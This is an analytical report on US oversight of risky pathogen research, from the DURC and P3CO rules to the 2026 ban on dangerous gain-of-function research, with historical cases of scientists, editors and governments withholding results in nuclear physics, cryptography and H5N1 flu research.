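The count may be this low because scientists proposed few such experiments, or because agencies failed to refer the ones they saw. GAO's findings make the second explanation hard to dismiss. GAO concluded that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", so the department could not be sure that it was reviewing every project it should, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* lists GAO's recommendation that the department write down a standard for "reasonably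 anticipated". The NSABB also found that NIH referred few projects, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, an article by U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns for more openness about such research. These findings don't prove that a dangerous project escaped review, but the low count doesn't rule it out.

### What the 2024 policy changed

The 2024 policy merged the DURC rules and P3CO into one system with two categories. Category 1 succeeded DURC and had a much longer list of agents. It covered all select agents (the germs and toxins whose possession, use and transfer US law regulates), every pathogen in Risk Group 4 (the most dangerous class in NIH's guidelines), and most of Risk Group 3. The number of listed effects rose from seven to nine. The definition of DURC also widened to include threats without "broad" consequences and results that someone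 could misuse after a minor modification.

Category 2 replaced P3CO and had no fixed list of agents. It covered work expected to produce, use or transfer a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, or an extinct or eradicated one such as the smallpox virus. Routine surveillance, vaccine production and the development of antiviral drugs would not normally be included. Category 2 projects needed a department-level review by officials who did not report directly to the head of the unit that might fund them. The reviewers had to determine, among other things, that the benefits to society justified the risks and that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The funding agency still made the final decision.

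The policy also set the standard GAO had asked for by defining "reasonably anticipated" outcomes as those that relevant experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood. The 2026 policy used a similar definition.

The mandatory rules did not cover computational work. The United States Government only encouraged institutions to oversee computer models, including AI, that could directly enable someone to design an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a novel agent or toxin. Under this voluntary guidance, an institution would consider whether the research should go ahead and, where appropriate, plan how to share the results and data responsibly. A university could ignore the guidance without risking its grants. A team could build such a model without review, but it would need review if it then proposed to make and test a design that fell into either category.

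The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes how Executive Order 14292, issued one day earlier, directed the White House science office to revise or replace it. NIH dropped its plans to implement the policy, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Connecticut. Institutions had already prepared for the change, but nobody found out how well the policy would have worked.

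### What is known about performance

The government collected figures on DURC under the 2012 policy, which asked agencies to report to the White House how many projects involved a listed agent, how many of those also matched a listed effect, and how many were DURC. The first counts were due within 60 and 90 days, with regular updates afterwards. In a 2026 report, GAO found that HHS told federal stakeholders how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens, along with their risks and safeguards, but did not report this more widely. Outsiders therefore lack the figures to work out how often IREs upheld a flag or how often a funder turned a project down. The 2024 policy would have required a joint public report each year on Category 2 experiments.

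More is known about what the people who run the system think of it. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, with 45 people from US research institutions, including biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants discussed the 2024 policy in two plenary sessions and 16 small groups, which produced more than 200,000 words of transcript. The organisers invited people through professional networks and aimed for a mix of institutions and roles, so the sample is not random. They identified quotations by session and not by speaker, so readers cannot separate the views of investigators from those of biosafety staff. The policy had also not yet taken effect when the participants discussed it.

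Most of them supported the policy's purpose but disliked the policy itself, which they found long and repetitive. They disagreed about terms such as "directly" and "minor modification". Several did not know what a risk mitigation plan should contain or who would judge whether it was good enough. One wanted to know whether the institution would have to go back through 200 existing protocols. Some expected the policy to produce paperwork and reassure the public without making anyone safer.

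Some of the complaints don't match the policy's text. One participant feared that the rule on changing a germ's host range would catch every experiment with *E. coli* on campus, but ordinary laboratory strains were not among the agents in Category 1. Another said the policy focused entirely on humans, although its list included the select agents that threaten animals and crops. The government had also published separate guidance with examples of mitigation measures. These mistakes are concerning because many of the participants had the job of explaining the policy to scientists. If specialists could misread which germs it covered, busy investigators probably would too.

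### Do lists miss the danger?

Critics of the DURC policies objected that a list of agents falls behind as biology advances. The National Academies had made this complaint about newer fields such as synthetic biology, and the pandemic gave critics another example. None of the 15 agents was a coronavirus, so an experiment that made a coronavirus more transmissible would not have triggered a DURC review, though P3CO might have applied. A participant in the workshop also worried that people would treat anything outside the list as automatically acceptable.

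NIH said the list was short because many institutions had never reviewed dual-use research. The government started with a small, well-defined set of projects and promised to consider expanding it. Institutions could review other work in the meantime, but the expansion took ten years, and voluntary review depends on each university's interest and budget.

A better defence of lists is that they are easy to apply. Everyone can agree on whether a freezer contains plague bacteria. Category 2 of the 2024 policy relied on a description instead, and the workshop showed that this was harder to apply. One participant said they would not have thought of mpox as a potential pandemic pathogen before its recent outbreaks. They feared both missing a germ and serving with a committee member who saw pandemic potential everywhere. The 2024 policy used a list for known dangers and a description for new ones,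 which seems a sensible compromise, but it leaves the hardest cases to the vaguer test.

### Investigators as judges of their own work

The system also depended on investigators to report themselves, which they have reason to avoid because a review can delay an experiment for months and a DURC finding can restrict what they publish. One workshop participant predicted that investigators would "become wordsmiths" who describe their projects in ways that avoid the rules. Gillum and colleagues also cite a finding by Basbug and others that investigators of high standing often resist safety requirements.

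NIH replied that investigators are often in the best position to understand how someone could misuse their results. This is true, particularly when an experiment turns out unexpectedly, but it doesn't address their incentives.

Under the 2014 policy, investigators had to report any work with a listed agent, whatever they thought of its effects, and the institutional review entity (IRE) then made its own decision. Concealing the agent would have been difficult, because all 15 listed agents were select agents and anyone who worked with them had to pass an FBI security risk assessment. Funding agencies also separately screened proposals and progress reports for dual-use research of concern. An investigator could still play down what an experiment was likely to do, because both the IRE and the agency relied largely on the investigator's account.

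The 2024 policy weakened this protection while extending the system to more agents. Investigators would have assessed both the agent and the likely outcome before referring a project, and the IRE would have reviewed it only if the investigators thought it might fall into one of the categories. The funding agency could have asked questions about any proposal, but it would have had to notice the problem first. A carefully worded description that might have misled the IRE under the 2014 rules could have kept the project from reaching it at all under the 2024 rules.

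## How the United States came to ban a category of biology

Under the oversight policies of 2012 to 2024, a worrying experiment could go ahead if its benefits were large enough and its safeguards good enough. Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, broke with that approach by suspending federally funded research that could be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and calling for a new policy to stop it. The CITI Program, a provider of research training, notes that the order also called for a strategy on DGOF research that receives no federal money.

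The concern behind the order predates the COVID-19 pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the public debate to 2011 and two NIH-funded projects on H5N1 bird flu. Later US policies applied the term "gain of function" only to work on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. COVID-19 strengthened the fear that an altered germ might escape from a laboratory, and when the new policy came out, lawmakers were still arguing over whether the virus had leaked from one in Wuhan, Nextgov reported.

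### The suspended projects

NIH issued its first notice on the order within two days. A second notice, on 18 June 2025, defined dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research and dealt with ending or suspending such projects. The University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025) summarised the second notice for its researchers. The Department of Agriculture also required reports of DGOF research, according to COGR (2025).

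The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, so the new policy was due in early September 2025. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that until a replacement appeared, it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

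News reports put the number of suspended projects at about 40. The figure comes from *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), published in the journal Science on 29 July. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the article, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), NIH said that 40 projects it had paused in 2025 would stay paused. NIH has since suspended at least a few more studies, so the total is probably somewhat higher.

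About half of the 40 involved tuberculosis. Antibiotics can cure the disease and it spreads slowly, so specialists do not usually expect the bacterium to cause a dangerous outbreak. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses, without using the viruses themselves. By comparison, only a handful of projects had ever gone through the special review for enhanced pandemic pathogens. NIH clearly read the order as covering much more than pandemic pathogens.

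### Seven outcomes and a further condition

The White House released the new policy on 28 July 2026. The twelve-page policy bars federal funding for DGOF research, for life-sciences research in countries of concern, and for research that institutions or people of concern conduct outside the United States.

The U.S. Government sets two conditions for calling a project dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The first is that the project seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes: a more harmful agent, disrupted immunity, resistance to countermeasures or detection, greater stability or spread, a changed host range, more susceptible hosts, or the re-creation of an extinct or eradicated agent. These outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 policy. Making an agent more harmful now includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical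 microbes built from mirror-image molecules).

The new policy has no list of agents, and matching a listed outcome can end a project instead of sending it to review. The 2012 wording also exempted work that disrupted immunity for a clinical or agricultural reason, but the new list does not. The last outcome on the new list covers rebuilding the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. A team led by an NIH scientist did work of this kind in 2012, according to Huxiu.

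Without a list, the policy's scope depends on its definition of a biological agent, which covers any microorganism, infectious material or component of either that can harm a living organism, spoil food or water, damage equipment or degrade natural resources. UCLA (2026) advises its researchers that the policy applies to all biological agents used in the life sciences. Bread mould would fit the definition, so the second condition has to be the main limit on what the policy covers.

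That condition is met if the research could result in "significant negative societal consequences". The government defines these as substantial harm to at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Smaller harms to several sectors, including tourism, hunting and fishing, can together meet the definition.

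The harm can also be an information hazard, so these reviewers, unlike an IRB, may treat what other people could do with a project's results as a reason against it.

### The line between barred and fundable

Potential DGOF research can still receive federal money, but only after review. The category uses the same seven outcomes and the same condition about society, and covers research that "could potentially" produce one of those outcomes. The government could therefore fund one proposal and bar another that involves the same germ, outcome and possible harm, depending on how likely the outcome is or whether the researchers are trying to bring it about.

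A non-trivial likelihood is enough to make research potential DGOF research, which needs review, and a substantial risk bars it, but the policy does not define a substantial risk. If a committee thinks that an experiment has a one-in-ten chance of producing a drug-resistant strain, the likelihood is non-trivial and the project needs review, but the committee cannot tell from the text whether the risk is also substantial. The American Society for Microbiology, which otherwise favours robust oversight, called the distinction "ambiguous as written" in a statement the day after the release (ASM, 2026).

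The footnote on medical countermeasures makes the ban less absolute than it first appears. The policy does not specify who weighs the countermeasures' benefit against the possible harm or how much benefit is enough. If a large benefit takes a project out of the DGOF category, the category depends partly on a risk-benefit review, and much vaccine research might pass. If it does not, the footnote has little effect on barred projects.

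Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist, told Reardon that the policy could turn out to be anything from too permissive to too restrictive. His doubts carry particular weight because he has advocated stricter controls on risky pathogen research.

### A tuberculosis project under the new rules

Suppose a university team wants to learn why tuberculosis takes months to cure. It plans to infect human immune cells in the laboratory, treat them with a standard antibiotic and study the bacteria that survive. The team does not want to create resistance, but some survivors may acquire it, and resistance to a useful drug is one of the seven outcomes.

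Before applying for a grant, the principal investigator must decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to the answer in writing. The assessment must cover biological, physical, technological, informational and "epistemic" risks, the last of which the policy does not define. The university official appointed as the contact for DGOF research certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. If the investigator thinks the project may qualify, they must also complete an initial risk-benefit analysis with the institutional review entity (IRE) before submitting the proposal.

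If the funding agency is considering the proposal, it asks the investigator and the IRE for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan for this project might require the team to use a strain that several other drugs still kill, and to destroy surviving bacteria after measuring them. It might also limit access to the laboratory or require the team to alert journal publishers before submitting a manuscript.

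The plan's status is confusing. A funded project must follow it, but under the policy's definitions it is not a way to allow either DGOF or potential DGOF research. Read literally, the policy would require the team to redesign the experiment until it had no potential to produce resistance, and the plan would then hardly be necessary. The government presumably means that the changes should keep a potential DGOF project from becoming an actual one.

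The agency sends the file to the independent third-party review body, a single committee for the whole government. Its members will be officials and specialists in subjects ranging from microbiology and veterinary countermeasures to ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies will be able to supply information. The committee should make its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the file, "to the extent practicable".

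The 90-day target covers only the committee's work. The policy sets no time limit for the university's assessment or for the agency's final decision, so the whole process could take much longer. The committee must also have a 30-day procedure, but only for projects that respond to a declared emergency or are critical to national security. The tuberculosis project would probably meet neither condition.

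If the agency funds the project, the IRE checks at least once a year that the team is following the plan. Suppose that in the second year one culture keeps growing at a dose that should have killed it. If this result only increases the risk that the project could become DGOF research, the team should halt and notify the IRE, the university's contact and the agency, who decide whether to change the plan or seek further review. If the work may already meet the DGOF definition, the investigator must halt immediately and notify all three within 24 hours.

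Research that achieves a listed outcome can count as DGOF research even if nobody intended the outcome. A single unexpected result could therefore make an approved project ineligible for government funding. The policy has no procedure for resuming such a project or deciding what to do with the resistant bacteria.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, objects that researchers cannot always predict the result of an experiment, which is why they do it. The duty to halt partly answers her objection, since it leaves some of the judgement until the result is known. Her objection still applies to the attestation, which the investigator has to sign before the work begins.

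### Penalties and audits

The government can revoke grants and withhold new life-sciences funding for up to five years for a deliberately false attestation or for a failure to "recognize and report" unanticipated DGOF research. An investigator who honestly overlooked the significance of the resistant culture would therefore risk the same penalties. The government may also treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the employer.

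Every grant recipient will have to confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, the federal law against obtaining public money through false statements. A university that falsely attests to compliance could therefore lose the grant and also be sued.

Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, fears that such penalties, together with broad duties to review and report, will push scientists away from valuable work, Huxiu reports. Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Nothing in the policy's text establishes that intention, but the effect Segal describes is plausible. An investigator who is unsure about a project can flag it and accept months of delay, call it safe and risk the penalties, or choose another subject, which nobody would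 record.

The policy does more than the 2024 rules to catch investigators who wrongly call a project safe. Agencies must now examine the attestations themselves and look for DGOF research that investigators and universities have missed. The review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum.

The prohibition applies only to federal money, despite the broad language about stopping DGOF research. A university that receives federal life-sciences funding must look for privately funded DGOF research on its premises and report it to its main federal funder every year. The government strongly encourages the university to stop such work but does not forbid it. An interagency group will explore rules or legislation for privately funded research.

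### Why ban rather than review

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit prohibition of DGOF research, which he considers a danger to American lives and national security. In a Wall Street Journal article that Nextgov quotes, he bases the policy on three principles: some categories of research are too risky to pursue; the whole biomedical enterprise must assess and monitor risk; and researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate and report it.

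Only the principle that some research is too risky to pursue supports a ban, while the other two would justify better reviews. But a committee that reviews experiments one at a time can be persuaded that a particular one is safe enough, and if it is wrong about a highly transmissible virus, nobody can undo the mistake. A ban protects against persuasive applicants, though only if people can tell which experiments it covers.

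Bhattacharya also argued in the article that funding agencies would no longer be able to evaluate their own projects. That is partly true. Agencies used to decide which projects to refer for further review. Now an outside committee will review every potential DGOF proposal that an agency is considering funding and publish an annual report on its recommendations. But the funding agencies set up the committee, and the agency that wants to fund a project receives the committee's recommendation and makes the decision.

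The ASM statement argues that the definitions are so broad that the ban would weaken the country's ability to deal with infectious diseases and prepare for outbreaks. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that other infectious-disease and biosafety experts share this worry. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Segal says he would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and training. Safer facilities would reduce the risk of an accident but do little to prevent the misuse of published results.

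The critics have not estimated how many vaccines or treatments the ban would delay, and NIH has not estimated how many accidents it would prevent. The society also represents scientists whose grants are at stake. The 2025 suspensions are better evidence for the critics, because officials working from a broad definition stopped research with little apparent connection to pandemics. Some of those projects may be able to resume, because the 2026 definition covers only research "with a biological agent", which would seem to exclude an antibody study that uses no pathogen or harmful component of one.

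### Designs that exist only on a computer

The policy generally does not cover purely computational research until somebody proposes to make the design. This makes sense as a protection against accidents, since a virus that exists only as a computer file cannot escape. It also suits an administration that wants to use AI to speed up biotechnology, one of the priorities of its Genesis Mission, described by Nextgov. It is harder to reconcile with the government's decision to count information hazards as a form of harm. The ban covers a laboratory that makes a dangerous virus and keeps the sequence secret, but not one that designs the virus on a computer and publishes the sequence, even though the published design might be more useful to an attacker.

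In place of a ban, the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group no deadline and no power to stop or restrict anything. It also no longer encourages universities to oversee risky computer models themselves, as the 2024 policy did.

Separate rules apply to turning a design into an organism, which usually means ordering synthetic DNA. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other technology executives and scientists called for mandatory screening of online DNA orders. In November NIH issued guidance under a new national screening policy. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, recipients of federal funding have until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow the policy. The guidance covers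 only federally funded buyers, so, like the DGOF ban, it doesn't apply to privately funded work.

### Whether the new system exists yet

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that the 2025 suspension will end once the guidance and the review body exist, and that agencies can then process the flagged projects under the new rules.

The deadlines are unclear, partly because the government dated the policy 20 July but released it on 28 July. In addition, one section gives the agencies 180 days to issue their implementation guidance, while another gives them 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. NIH has announced that it will work to the 120-day deadline.

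| Task | Time allowed | Deadline from 20 July | Deadline from 28 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the review body | 90 days | 18 October 2026 | 26 October 2026 |
| Issue guidance to research institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Publish the list of foreign entities of concern | 120 days | 17 November 2026 | 25 November 2026 |
| Set up IREs and appoint contacts at institutions | 180 days | 16 January 2027 | 24 January 2027 |

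Science gave 26 October as the date for the review body, counting from the release, as Cobb (2026) does in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. CIDRAP expected implementation in mid-November, which fits the earlier date.

The deadline for the review body has passed on either count. The Harvard Medical School list, which has entries up to 16 November 2026, mentions neither the creation of the body nor any NIH guidance on DGOF research. It keeps the policy on a watchlist of future changes, describes the flagged projects as still paused and advises institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. A list for one university's researchers cannot prove that the government has not set up the body, but its compilers would have had good reason to include such news. The guidance was not yet overdue on 16 November, but was due within nine days.

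## How results have been withheld after the work was done

The ban on DGOF research can stop an experiment, but it has no effect on results that already exist. The only way to prevent harm then is to keep those results from spreading. Researchers can hold a paper back, an editor can cut the details, or a government can forbid publication. People have tried all three, in nuclear physics, cryptography and virology, and most of the attempts failed within months.

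### Fission in 1939

At the end of 1938, scientists in Europe discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' letters and interviews with them, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues thought the reaction would not work and that secrecy had no place in science. When he raised the idea again in New York in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain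 reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, that physicists might need to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he deferred to the majority and asked the Physical Review to delay the Columbia papers. After the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial number, how many neutrons each fission releases.

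Szilard and his friends cabled a well-designed scheme to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so the submission date would prove who had been first, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan and expected the journal Nature and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr agreed to it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The organisers also recruited the editor of the Physical Review, who handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States.

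The French refused in early April. They complained that an American press release had already announced the discovery in February, but that release described a harmless side effect observed by a laboratory in Washington, which a later release confused with the discovery. Joliot also believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team feared that if rivals published first, it would struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power. As far as the French knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community, and they thought that manuscripts passing around four countries would reach Germany anyway. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's account of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter sent to the Physical Review before all the Americans had joined. Weart's version is more reliable because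 he quotes the cables.

Joliot could refuse without penalty, and his refusal was enough to end the scheme. Columbia released its papers. On 22 April Nature printed the French estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but many physicists concluded from the estimate that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began supporting research on nuclear energy.

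### The committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States kept publishing almost as before. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and told the editor of the Physical Review that someone should make inquiries in Washington before it was published, since the government had shown an interest in the subject (Szilard 1940). The government did not want to decide what should be withheld, and in April an admiral observing a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

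Physicists withheld results one paper at a time. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, persuaded him to keep it secret. Later that year German scientists measured the same quantity, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that claim, but the figure would have exposed the German error. The secrecy may also have misled the British, who also regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

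Louis Turner at Princeton had meanwhile worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which would itself undergo fission. He held his paper back at Szilard's request. On 15 June 1940, however, the Physical Review printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, reported the first step of the process Turner had described. They had not seen its connection with fission. Authors cannot be relied on to withhold a result if they don't recognise its danger, so somebody else has to read the manuscript.

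Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his position at the National Research Council to get a committee on publications set up, and wrote to journal editors asking them to send it papers on fission before printing them. The reviewers passed the manuscripts around by mail, released the harmless ones and sent the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

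Authors and editors could still refuse, but the German victory in France had changed their minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Within a few weeks the committee covered all American fission research, without government involvement.

Some of this secrecy lasted for the rest of the war. According to a Physical Review Focus article that karvind quotes in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, the Physical Review did not print the paper announcing the discovery of plutonium until several months after the bombing of Nagasaki. Review also spread to other subjects. TIME reported that scientific bodies had announced voluntary censorship of all US scientific publications, and that the Physical Review had so little non-secret research to print that it came out monthly instead of twice a month.

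### Secret from creation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made secrecy a legal duty. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) explains that the Act created a category of information called Restricted Data, which is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if an academic with no connection to a federal programme works it out alone. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material used in them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. No official has to examine a result before the restriction applies, and its author gets no hearing.

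Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist who worked on declassification, described a committee's view that concealing scientific information could not contribute to national security in the long term.

In 1979 the government used the Act to try to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine had sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy. The department had replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them, but the editors had declined. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the federal district court for the Western District of Wisconsin issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March, after hearing both sides, and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

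US courts rarely allow the government to stop a publication in advance. Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement and that Morland's article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But he found that it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by sparing it "blind alleys". He relied on what he called the disparity of risk, because a later court could correct a wrongful restraint on a magazine but not a thermonuclear war. This reasoning depends much more on the size of the worst outcome than on its likelihood. A government could make the same argument about any technical detail of a sufficiently terrible weapon, however little it helped a foreign designer.

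The experts disagreed about how much the article revealed. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had himself written about the hydrogen bomb, said the article's key ideas were not in the public literature. Other scientists, in a statement printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, said the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript. They thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could derive it from public sources. Warren considered appointing a panel to advise the court but decided it would only add to the conflicting opinions.

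In June the magazine asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction. Two government reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because somebody had declassified them by mistake. The government conceded that one of them revealed all three concepts it was trying to protect. In his June decision in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren ruled that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, although he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. The ruling may be legally sound, but an injunction against the magazine could not keep the concepts from a foreign agent who had already copied the report.

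By the time of this ruling, the government had already acted on the leak at Los Alamos. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, it reclassified the reports and closed the library after an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found them there. It also classified a letter in which physicists at Argonne National Laboratory had pointed a senator to public sources for the secret. Seven newspapers printed the letter. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the government gave up after other newspapers had published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979.

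The article was withheld for about eight months. The Progressive claimed that the attempt to suppress it had disclosed far more technical information than the article contained. That claim served the magazine's interests, but without the lawsuit few newspapers would have been interested in a physicists' letter about bomb design. Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the appeal was dismissed, so the higher courts never decided whether such an injunction is constitutional.

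### The cryptographers' voluntary review

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. Then university researchers developed public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, discover weaknesses in the codes they already used, or learn how to attack American ones.

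The first attempts at control were clumsy. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at an upcoming symposium might break arms export law. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to ensure the universities would provide legal backing. The NSA's director said the employee had acted on his own initiative.

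The Patent Office also imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida had invented at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no justification and did not say how long the order would last or whether he could appeal. After widespread protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978, and a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler that October. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the NSA had not asked the scrambler's inventors for their views.

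In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education convened a study group of nine people, including mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not assess how much secrecy was needed. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly and, as far as it could, explain any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could turn to a committee of five, with two members appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and publishers did not have to take part, and those who did could ignore the agency's advice.

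Davida, the group's only dissenter, argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and that a voluntary procedure might lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce nonetheless calls the scheme a failure and quotes a judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That judgement is hard to reconcile with 46 papers in a field that published fewer than 100 a year, though many researchers evidently did not take part. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the procedure was still in effect, that the agency had asked for few changes, and that there had apparently been no lasting chilling effect on academic research. But we can't tell from the small number of requests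 how much danger the review prevented, because researchers were free not to submit worrying papers.

Funding disputes caused more obvious delays. In the summer of 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that results from two proposed projects, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would harm national security if published openly. Adleman got his grant that December, on condition that he give the foundation up to 60 days to review any potentially classifiable results before publication. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the review clause. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest did not get his grant until September 1981, after the two sides had agreed on different wording.

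The NSA complained that by the time it received a manuscript, a journal and its referees already had it, and it feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. A 1989 case showed how little control the agency had over a paper that colleagues had already read. Xerox had submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle to the government while seeking an export licence for a program. According to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, a New York Times article, the company said the NSA had asked it not to publish, while the agency said it had no record of a review. Merkle had already given copies to several colleagues. One of them, worried about the restriction, passed a copy to John Gilmore, who distributed it.

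The agency had few ways to compel authors who did not cooperate. It had suggested that it might enforce restrictive laws, most probably the arms export rules. But Justice Department lawyers had concluded in a 1978 memorandum that using those rules to restrain cryptographic ideas developed in the private sector was unconstitutional, and courts later had to decide whether computer code counts as speech. As the field grew and companies joined it, the review covered less of the important work because it depended on the goodwill of a small group of academics.

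### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people and does not pass easily between them, but more than half of the patients with confirmed infections up to 2011 had died. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made viruses with H5N1 components that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. Fouchier's team altered an H5N1 virus and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread by itself. Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka his to Nature.

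In December 2011 the government's biosecurity board, the NSABB, recommended that both papers appear without the methods and details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, so the authors and journals could have published everything. The government chose to persuade them instead of classifying the work. Both journals wanted a way to send the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. These included health laboratories in countries where H5N1 was circulating, which could use the details to look for the dangerous mutations in samples from birds and patients.

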